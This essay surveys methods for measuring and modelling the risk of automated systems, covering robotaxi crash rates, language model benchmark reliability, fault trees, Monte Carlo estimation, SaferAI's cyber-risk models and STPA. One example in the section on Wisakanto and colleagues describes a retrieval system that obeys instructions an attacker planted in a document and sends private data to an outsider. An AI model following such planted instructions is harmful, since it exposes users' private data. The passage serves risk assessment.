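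Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in those cities. In Los Angeles, its taxis drove 67.1 million miles without a serious crash, so the rate is below 0.045 per million miles at 95 per cent confidence, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, they had driven only 8.6 million miles, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would average about two serious crashes over that distance and would have none about 15 per cent of the time. Austin is borderline, with an upper limit of 0.14 against a human rate of 0.17.

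Waymo compares its taxis with all human drivers in the area, including those who are drunk or tired. It has adjusted the benchmark for where in each city its taxis drive, and has raised the human injury figures to account for crashes unreported to the police. It would also like to compare its taxis with unimpaired, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles those drivers cover.

Insurance claims give some idea of how much the choice of comparison group matters. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Better cars therefore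 explain little of the difference, though this comparison does not separate out careful drivers.

Waymo has an interest in these results, so an independent check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, carried one out for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies must report much smaller incidents involving automated vehicles, such as contact with a parking gate, than human drivers report to the police. The researchers reduced 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents, and excluded those that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or occurred while a human was driving. They read each of the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. If fewer than two of the three agreed, they settled the case by discussion.

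IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and compares them with human crashes over 222 billion miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. With 64 crashes, the 95 per cent interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.99 to 1.63. This interval allows for chance but not for misjudgements in reading the accounts, which could raise or lower the rate.

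Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent in this study, almost the same as Waymo's own 82 per cent. The two analyses differ more in San Francisco, where IIHS reports a 35 per cent reduction in police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes. They count different outcomes over different periods. IIHS also used human crash rates for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its taxis work and humans crash more often. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent above the human rate, based on a small sample.

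An overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's taxis ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. An engineer who wanted to reduce the remaining risk would need this breakdown, because the overall rate doesn't show what to change.

These results cover only Waymo. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for its competitors, which publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company with an unusually small share of intersection crashes has few of them or has many crashes of other kinds.

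### Language models that are usually right

Language models have no obvious unit of use comparable to a mile of driving, so researchers usually report the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this share hides unreliability. Its test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

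The researchers tested 18 models. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. All five scored 100 per cent when a family of question variants counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in four attempts. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and related variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent, with individual scores from 80.5 to 92.4.

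Which score matters depends on the use. Someone who can check an answer and ask again will benefit from the best of several attempts. But an automated process may have to read 20 pictures in a row without a mistake. At 97 per cent accuracy per picture, it would succeed only 54 per cent of the time if the errors were independent, which they probably are not. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a process that works only with text would do better than this, and one with many difficult pictures would do worse.

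These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, tested in May and June 2026, got it wrong in at least one of four attempts. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it makes the questions unrepresentative of everyday requests. The test also leaves out tasks in which a model uses tools or works through many steps, and it treats all errors alike, although miscounting tablets may be more harmful than miscounting mugs.

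Even if the 544 questions were representative, they would be too few to demonstrate high reliability. By the zero-failure formula, a perfect score would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 180, at 95 per cent confidence. If the four variants in a family tended to succeed or fail together, the test would provide closer to 136 questions' worth of evidence, and the limit would be about 1 in 45. To support a rate of one error in 10,000 requests, a developer would need about 30,000 independent requests from real use, a correct answer to check each response against, and no errors.

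### What drift and updates do to a measured rate

The calculations for cars, runway signs and language models all assume that the failure rate is constant, that failures are independent, that test conditions are representative of real use, and that the system stays the same. These assumptions fail for different reasons.

Even if a system's failure rate varies with the weather, a test gives the correct average rate when it contains rain, fog and sunshine in the same proportions as later use. Drift changes those proportions. Suppose a braking system has 0.2 unintended brakings per million kilometres on clear roads and 5 on snow. If 2 per cent of the distance driven is on snow, the average is about 0.3 per million, below a limit of one. If the share of snow rises to 20 per cent, the average is about 1.2, and the same car with the same software exceeds the limit.

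Engineers who know the failure rate for each condition can recalculate the average when the proportions change, as the method of Herd and colleagues does, but only for conditions that the test included. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271.3 million miles provide almost no information about how its taxis would perform in a snowy winter. Concept drift is even harder to correct for, because it changes which outputs count as errors. After a utility reclassifies a faint leakage current as dangerous, an old count of missed faults omits the faint currents that the system failed to flag.

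The assumption that failures are independent can be wrong from the first day, even without drift. A network that brakes for the shadow of a particular bridge will do so whenever the light is the same, so 100 cars driving past that bridge provide much less information than 100 cars on different roads. Because all the cars in a fleet run the same software, a power cut that darkens the traffic lights in one district may cause dozens of them to fail in a single evening. An analyst who treats these failures as independent will calculate too narrow a confidence interval, and a year without such failures may only mean that there was no power cut.

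Earlier evidence may no longer apply after a software update. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system's design or functions can shift its behaviour considerably. On the strictest view, evidence must be collected afresh for every release. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether each release is safe enough before it goes out, and later uses its crash record to check that process.

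A large fleet can repeat part of the check quickly. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so 14.3 million miles without one would show with 95 per cent confidence that a new release was better than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it would need about a month. Showing that the release was ten times better would take 143 million miles, or more than nine months at that pace, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then. Passengers and pedestrians would also bear the risk while the fleet gathered the evidence.

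Retraining is a common response to drift, but it replaces the system whose failure rate was measured, which is a harder problem for smaller operators. If the utility with 40 high-impedance faults a year retrains its classifier every quarter, each version will face about ten faults. Even if a version catches all ten, the utility can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below 26 per cent. It could retrain less often and keep a classifier it has measured well, but that classifier may be going out of date. It could instead test each version on staged faults and old recordings, provided these still resemble what happens on its lines.

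## The view that risk should be modelled from hazard to harm

Risk modellers split the path from hazard to harm into steps, estimate how often each step happens, and combine the estimates into a frequency of harm. This lets them estimate the risk without waiting for enough incidents to count. A utility that expects one serious fire in 50 years, for example, cannot find out the rate by counting fires, and even its missed faults take years to accumulate.

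The steps that lead to a harm are usually more common than the harm itself, so there is more evidence about them, and some of it can come from other sources. In the invented district, for example, power lines fall 40 times a year. To estimate how often a spark in dry scrub becomes a serious fire, the utility can also use records of fires started by cigarettes or farm machinery.

The result is in a unit that people can compare with a limit. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. They add that a model shows which step most limits the whole chain, and so where a safeguard or a further test would help most.

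### Fault trees and event trees

The method became established in nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*. Its analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

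An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches forward. When a line falls, an alarm may or may not sound. If it doesn't, a patrol may find the line, and if no patrol finds it, the arc may start a serious fire. Multiplying the frequency of falling lines by the probabilities along the branch that ends in a fire gives the frequency of fires. This method gave the earlier figure of 0.01 fires a year for the district with patrols.

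A fault tree goes the other way, from a failure back to its causes. Suppose the utility adds a second protection device. Now there is no alarm only if the classifier's alarm fails *and* the second device fails. The classifier's alarm fails if the classifier misses the fault *or* the communications link is down. For independent causes A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) P(B)

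If the classifier misses 10 per cent of faults and the link is down 1 per cent of the time, the classifier's alarm fails with probability 0.109. If the second device misses 30 per cent of faults, the probability of no alarm is 0.109 × 0.3, or about 0.033. With this figure in the event tree, the district has one serious fire in about 300 years instead of one in 100.

Much of that improvement disappears if the two devices share a weakness. Suppose both read the same current sensor, which is dead 2 per cent of the time. The probability of no alarm would then be 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.033, or 0.052, and the district would have a fire about once every 190 years.

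Engineers can represent shared causes with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. It is unrelated to the neural network that classifies the faults. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. In this case, arrows run from the sensor to both devices.

A Bayesian network also allows engineers to reason backwards from evidence. If a crew stages a fault and neither device responds, the probability that the sensor is dead rises from 2 per cent to 0.02/0.052, or about 38 per cent. It would be sensible to check the sensor before retraining the classifier.

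### Three factors, each uncertain tenfold

These calculations use single numbers, although an engineer who puts the second device's miss rate at 30 per cent may mean somewhere between 10 and 60. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for estimating companies' losses from cyberattacks, uses ranges instead. Analysts estimate how often threatening events happen, how likely one is to cause a loss, and how large the loss would be, then multiply the three.

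Suppose a company can estimate each factor only to within a tenfold range: 100 to 1,000 events a year, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an event leads to a loss, and $10,000 to $100,000 per loss. The three lowest values give a loss of $10,000 a year, and the three highest give $10 million. This thousandfold range is little help to a manager deciding whether to spend $200,000 on a safeguard.

The extremes require all three factors to be at the same end of their ranges, which is unlikely if the factors are independent. Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to work out how unlikely they are. A computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the three, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of the annual loss.

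The table assumes that each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, so that 100 to 316 events are as probable as 316 to 1,000. (This case is simple enough to calculate exactly, without a simulation.)

| Relation between the factors | Middle 90% of results | Average | Chance of more than $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $47,000 to $2.1 million | $0.6 million | 17% |
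| All high or all low together | $14,000 to $7.1 million | $1.4 million | 33% |

When the factors are independent, the top of the likely range is about 46 times the bottom, far less than 1,000 times. The median loss is about $316,000 in both rows. The averages are higher than the median because a few very bad combinations raise them, and those combinations are more common when the factors move together.

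The errors in the estimates also have to be independent. If one anxious analyst set all three ranges, the true values may all lie near the bottom of those ranges, even if the events themselves are unrelated. The second row is then closer to the truth, and a simulation that treats the factors as independent will give too narrow a range.

### Broad bands for likelihood and severity

Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineering discipline that developed around these trees. It works best when engineers can divide a system into parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers cannot divide general-purpose AI systems this way, and that such systems can also fail in ways nobody has seen before. Its method therefore aims for rough estimates of many risks instead of precise estimates of a few.

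Assessors work through a list of a system's aspects in four categories: capabilities, specialist knowledge, "affordances" (such as its tools and access), and the parts of society or nature that it could harm. They imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. Then they write out the pathway from the system to the harm, working forwards from one and backwards from the other.

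One of their examples is an AI system that answers questions from a collection of documents and can add new documents by itself. An attacker plants a document that contains instructions. Later the system retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider.

The assessors give each pathway a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. The highest likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10 over the period of the assessment, and the lowest covers anything beyond 1:10¹². To choose a level, they estimate the steps separately, as in this simplified case:

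P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Multiplying probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 would give 0.001, or one in 1,000. A standard table turns each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The assessors also record their evidence and assumptions so a reviewer can challenge a particular step.

Broad bands suit AI risk, which nobody can estimate precisely, but they are too coarse to measure how much a safeguard reduces it. The seven likelihood levels between the highest and the lowest span eleven powers of ten, so some cover more than a tenfold range. A safeguard that halves the probability of harm will often leave the level unchanged.

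The results are also biased upward by design. When members of a team still disagree after discussion, they keep the highest estimate, and the summary for each group of aspects shows only its worst pathway. These rules work well for drawing attention to dangers, but they do not produce an expected loss. A group with one pathway at level 5 gets the same headline figure as a group with ten, although a separate matrix counts them. The workbook for the method was still in early user testing, and experts who reviewed it asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin.

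### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, wants risk to be estimated in dollars a year, with a range around the estimate. Murray and colleagues set out its method in six steps, which they developed using AI-assisted cyberattacks as an example.

They begin by choosing scenarios. Combining their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possibilities, and they keep a small number that are plausible, representative of past attacks, or likely to become easier with AI. The second step is to write each scenario as a product:

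annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so P(success) is itself the product of the stages' probabilities of success, each conditional on success at the previous stage.

Splitting a stage further makes each estimate simpler, but experts who judge the parts may each imagine a different route, so the product of their estimates may not describe any real attack. An expert who judges the whole stage can draw on experience of how such attempts usually end. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when they think an expert can estimate the part.

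In the third step, they estimate the harm that occurs without AI, using statistics, incident reports and case studies. In the fourth, they choose an indicator of what an AI system can do. They use scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because these are cheap and available for many systems.

The fifth step uses expert judgement to link the indicator to the risk. Each expert estimates what the value of a factor would be if an AI system could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and estimate again. This is a form of the Delphi method, which collects expert estimates in repeated rounds.

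Finally, software fits a distribution to each answer and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. For quantities such as the damage per attack, the mean of the distribution is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where *a* and *b* are its lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the most likely one. In each run, the software draws every factor from the same expert's answers. One person's high estimates therefore stay together, which partly deals with the problem of the anxious analyst.

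### Nine estimates of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five invented experts.

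In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than with no AI. The increase came mainly from more attacks in some scenarios, and from a higher chance of success or greater damage in others.

In the remaining two scenarios, expected losses fell. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall came from the shape of the estimates. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI estimate. If damage runs from $10,000 to $100,000 and is most likely $20,000, the formula for the mean gives about $32,000. Narrowing the range to between $10,000 and $30,000, with the same most likely value, lowers the mean to $20,000 without any change in the attacks.

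In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' probabilities differed by only 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Such gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If three quantities are each half as large, their product is one-eighth as large. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

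These figures describe the risk before safeguards, when attackers can use the AI without restriction, and they leave out any new defences. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying them by the probability that an attacker gets past the AI developer's safeguards, but have not yet done so. They also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### Following one chain or mapping many causes

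AI companies publish thresholds at which they would add safeguards or hold back a model, but many of these describe only what the model can do, not how likely harm is. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a Bayesian network in which AI capabilities, attackers' behaviour and defences together determine the probability that harm passes a stated limit. They illustrate it with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

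In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare this proposal with SaferAI's. Both use a Bayesian network for their calculations, but each of SaferAI's models follows one kind of attack in detail, so a defender can see which stage to strengthen. Attacks that nobody modelled count as zero, so participants in the workshop warned that the total may be only a lower bound. A company can use a lower bound to help compare two safeguards, but not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

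A broader network can include defences and many interacting causes, but the modeller has to fill in a probability table for each node, and a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. An ordinary Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who adapt to each other.

Dependence between factors is a problem for both approaches. Five factors form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others.

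The 22 experts at the workshop leaned towards building several models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which could be enough for a decision. Agreement is less reassuring if both models rely on the same experts or omit the same scenario.

### How accurate the experts are

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that nuclear power regulators have long used expert estimates. There is so far little evidence of how accurate such estimates are for AI risks.

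Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by altering three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending him the list. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three values, and it does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses lay far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts probably overstate their certainty. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently because the expert had not considered that figure. Such checks can reveal inconsistency, but a group's estimates may be wrong even if they are consistent.

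Researchers can also ask experts to estimate harm directly, without splitting it into steps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk would be over five years. One of the two scenarios they considered assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A panel of this size limits the effect of one person's eccentric view, but it does not correct a mistake that most of the field shares. A utility also cannot learn much about its own classifier from estimates for whole categories of risk.

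Language models are a cheaper source of estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites research in which they came close to the accuracy of human crowds when forecasting events whose outcomes are now known. This is better evidence of accuracy than agreement with other experts, although a question with a known outcome may be easier than one about an attack that has never happened. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when language models estimate the dangers of systems like themselves.

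### Checking a model against incidents

The best test of a model is to compare its predictions with what happens. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some kind of attack by ten, and yearly records show no change, Murray and colleagues would review the model's estimates and structure. One of their models predicts a large rise in one form of ransomware attack once AI systems can solve every task in one of the benchmarks. They expect it to be big enough for companies that track attacks to notice. They also want to publish predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI.

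Such tests are difficult to run on cybercrime because victims hide attacks, records seldom show whether AI was involved, and AI systems' abilities change at the same time as the attacks.

A utility has an easier task because it can check each step separately. Suppose its model predicts four missed faults a year, but patrols and repair crews find 12. If the true average were four, 12 or more would occur in fewer than one year in 1,000, so the model is almost certainly wrong. The utility could then compare the total number of faults with the expected 40 to see whether the classifier is missing a larger share of faults or more lines are falling.

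The last step is much harder to check. If the true rate is one serious fire in 50 years, there is still about a 10 per cent chance of at least one in the first five years. A fire in year three would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model was right.

### False precision

Critics object that a figure such as $316,000 a year looks like a measurement even when it comes from three guesses. Some modellers share this concern. Participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, and Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands partly to avoid false precision.

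Murray and colleagues reply that people can correct an explicit number. A forecast of four missed faults a year can be checked against what happens, while a warning that risk will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome. Numbers also help people find the source of a disagreement. Suppose two engineers' estimates of how often fires will occur differ tenfold because one thinks patrols find half of the silent faults and the other thinks they find 95 per cent. The utility can settle the matter by testing the patrols.

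This is a good reply for any step that somebody will check. It is weaker where no check is possible, because a bad guess can go uncorrected for years and look more respectable than "we don't know". Ranges help only if people keep them with the number, and a busy manager may remember just the average. The reply also doesn't answer critics who hold that software failures are not random events and so have no such probability to estimate.

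Rare disasters need to be modelled separately, as Murray and colleagues recommend. SaferAI's experts give ranges for the average value of each factor, not for the worst single event. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the total when a few enormous losses account for much of the harm.

### From attackers to drift

Murray and colleagues developed their method for large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. They say these risks share an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They do not claim that it works for bias or effects on employment. A fault classifier whose inputs drift has the steps and the measurable harm but no actor.

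Most of the structure still applies. The utility would replace attackers and attempts with the number of faults a year, and the chance of a successful attack with the chance that a fault goes unnoticed and starts a fire. The baseline would be the classifier's miss rate before the inputs changed. The utility would also have better evidence than the cyber modellers, because it could measure misses on its own staged faults instead of relying on experts to guess what a benchmark score implies.

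Wisakanto and colleagues account for such hazards more explicitly. They separate harms that arise when an AI system does something dangerous well from "incompetence-based" harms, which arise from its limitations and errors. Drift belongs in the second group, and they note that established metrics such as accuracy and robustness readily measure some of these failures. They expect the larger harms to come from competence, so their method is not primarily for classifiers that slowly get worse.

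Drift is hard to model with an event tree because it may have no initiating event. A power line falls at a particular moment, but humidity can rise over a whole season and increase the miss rate as it does. The modeller then has to divide the year into periods with different miss rates and estimate how likely each kind of change is. There may be too few past changes to base these estimates on, in which case the utility still needs expert judgement.

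The assumption that the steps from hazard to harm are independent is also harder to defend. A wet season might cause both the classifier and the second device to make errors, bring down more lines and slow the patrols, but also make a fire less likely when a line falls. A model that changes only the classifier's miss rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models are snapshots, and participants in their workshop generally agreed that new evidence should trigger an update regardless of schedule. A model built from steps is easier to update than a single measured failure rate. When the utility retrains its classifier, it has to re-estimate the miss rate and any overlap between the classifier's misses and the second device's, but it can keep its estimates of how often lines fall and how often a spark in dry scrub becomes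 a serious fire.

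## The view that failure probabilities mislead and use should be restricted instead

A risk model needs a probability for every step between hazard and harm. Some safety engineers doubt that software failures have probabilities as hardware failures do, and would rather decide where a system may operate and what it must never do. Heidy Khlaaf (2023) makes this argument about AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which the security firm Trail of Bits published and which appeared on the preprint server arXiv in 2026.

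Khlaaf bases her argument on a difference between hardware and software failures. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will break, but engineers can measure how often thousands of identical relays break and calculate from this how often the whole machine will fail. They call such failures random. Software failures are systematic, which means they come from a design mistake, such as letting two parts of a program change the same stored value at once. The program will keep failing in those circumstances until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf concludes that measuring software as if it failed at random is infeasible, and that trying to do so does not uncover the design mistakes.

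Makers of conventional safety-critical software respond with strict development methods, such as those in the aircraft guidelines. Khlaaf doubts that these are enough for learned models. The methods rely on engineers determining what a program does through its design and construction, but the design of a learned model determines only how it learns. Nobody wrote the rule the grid classifier uses to distinguish a fallen line from an ordinary disturbance, so a reviewer has no written rule to check.

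Khlaaf adds that a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers asked. Her example is an automated car that has to be in the right lane before a turn. A car that always manages this has a failure rate of zero on that requirement, even if it cuts in and forces a cyclist to swerve. She therefore writes a separate safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. She is right that a component's failure rate would miss this harm, but that is a reason to count a different event, such as forced swerves per thousand kilometres.

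### A hazard entry for a skin-cancer classifier

Khlaaf's remedy is to define an operational design domain before assessing anything. She extends this idea from automated driving to AI systems in general. She notes that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles. Similarly, an assessor should evaluate one application of a general-purpose model at a time.

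The assessor describes the application's field, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise (such as the training data or an interface), any protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. The assessor then goes through combinations of these and asks what could go wrong in each.

One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a neural network that classifies skin lesions. The hazard is that the training data do not properly represent some groups of patients. The trigger is using the network on a non-white skin tone, and the network may then classify a cancer as benign or fail to find it. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, where 2 means "critical", the second-worst of four severity levels, and B means "probable", the second-highest of five likelihood levels. The assessor would then choose safeguards, rate the hazard again and repeat until no undesirable risk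 remains. In her template, the columns for the safeguards and the new rating are blank.

The letter B is a judgement about probability. Khlaaf says that determining likelihoods is beyond the scope of her paper, but her procedure requires them to rank hazards and to decide when to stop adding safeguards. Elsewhere she rates the chance of biased text from a language model as "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, without stating whether this is per answer, per user or per year. If it is per answer, a service that gives a million answers a day would produce 1,000 to 100,000 biased ones.

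Under her framework, an assessor therefore still needs probabilities. She argues only against getting them by treating a learned model like a relay with a known failure rate. For the skin classifier, a hospital could do better than a letter. Suppose it sees 20 melanomas a year in patients with darker skin, and finds from labelled images that the network misses 30 per cent of these, compared with 10 per cent in other patients. That is about four extra missed cancers a year, and the hospital can check whether retraining reduces the number.

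### Losses without a broken part

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find harms that a list of component failures would miss. It is a worst-case method, so its standard form does not need likelihoods. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions according to its model of the process, which for a person is what they believe is happening.

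In STPA, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as a live line lying on the ground. The analysts then draw the control loop. In the invented district, the classifier alerts the operator, the operator can shut down the supply, and the meters and patrols provide feedback. For each control action, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe.

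| How a control action can be unsafe | Example: shutting down the supply |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The operator ignores an alarm after a week of false ones |
| Somebody takes it when it causes a hazard | The operator cuts off a clinic because of a false alarm |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator waits for a patrol to confirm the fault while the arc burns |
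| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The operator restores the supply before the crew has removed the line |

For each unsafe action, the analysts work out how it could happen and write a constraint to prevent it. To prevent a late shutdown, they might require the operator to cut the supply within two minutes of an alarm unless a camera shows the line in place. Before that change, the scrub could burn even if the classifier detected the fault, the alarm sounded and the operator followed the rules. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point for AI that a loss can happen even when every component in the loop is operating properly.

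Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to doctors who use an AI system to help with diagnosis. They identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. For example, a doctor may fail to verify the system's diagnosis, or may misread an explanation that is technically correct but does not match how the doctor thinks about the case. They derived a constraint for each unsafe action and condensed the results into six design guidelines, one of which is that the interface should point out conflicting explanations.

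Hagiwara and colleagues also tried to measure such conflicts by comparing techniques that highlight which parts of an image influenced a network's diagnosis. They treat disagreement between the techniques as a warning sign. On 40 images of moles and melanomas, the areas highlighted by two of the techniques had a mean intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.13 (standard deviation about 0.1). They class anything up to 0.4 as low agreement, so the warning would appear for nearly every patient, and doctors would probably learn to ignore it. Their example of the warning scored 0.363, much higher than average. Their list of things to prevent is sensible, but they have not yet evaluated the interface with clinicians, so there is no evidence that it prevents them.

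*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* provides a larger example, from radiotherapy. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) studied a highly automated system that makes a new treatment plan from a scan taken during the session. From 119 control actions, they identified 496 unsafe ones. Most arose from interactions between staff and the system, and the most common causes were accidental omissions, rushing and lack of training. The researchers then judged whether existing checks would catch each unsafe action and concentrated on the 239 that the checks might miss. This judgment involves a rough estimate of probability, though not a numerical one.

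In more than 600 treatment sessions, the clinic has observed no unsafe action that was missing from the list. Assuming staff would have noticed one, the rate of unlisted unsafe actions is below about 1 in 200 sessions, at 95 per cent confidence, by the zero-failure formula. The team was still revising the analysis during the first year of treatments, so this is an imperfect test of whether it could predict unsafe actions. Foote and colleagues also changed the workflow as they went along, so they could not measure how much their safeguards reduced errors.

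STPA is harder to apply when a single network turns sensor readings directly into movement, because analysts cannot easily separate its control actions. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues adapted the method in *RL-STPA* (2026) for a drone that learns to deliver packages in a forest. They divide its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and propose testing the phases with wind of up to 40 miles per hour, fog, sensor noise and delayed controls. The results would set the limits within which the drone may fly. The researchers also aim to quantify how likely each loss scenario is, which reintroduces the probabilities that standard STPA leaves out.

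### How a fixed fault can have a failure rate

Reliability theorists accept that software fails systematically but argue that probabilities still apply to it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that "systematic" describes how a fault leads to failure: a program that fails on one input will always fail on that input until somebody corrects it. But nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so failures in use are still uncertain. For example, if a utility's classifier misses every power line that falls on sand, and one fallen line in ten lands on sand, then it misses one fallen line in ten.

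Design faults can have very different rates. Littlewood cites records from large IBM systems in which each fault in the most active class appeared about once in 19 months of use. Each fault in the least active class, which made up about a third of the faults, appeared about once in 5,000 years.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives two counterexamples. In one, a program counts its own runs but cannot count past 65,535, so it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. In the other, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. Applying the zero-failure formula the day before would have given an upper bound of about one failure per 11,700 hours, at 95 per cent confidence.

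In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that neither case meets the conditions for such a calculation. The runs of the counting program are not independent, because each result depends on how many runs came before. The other program takes the date as an input, so four years without a leap day provide no evidence about how it behaves on one.

Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor have a practical point, because engineers do not always know what the inputs are. Ladkin himself describes an experiment at sea in which jamming satellite navigation signals stopped a ship's radar. The radar's manufacturer said the radar did not use those signals, but one small component relied on them for timing.

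### When a past failure rate still applies

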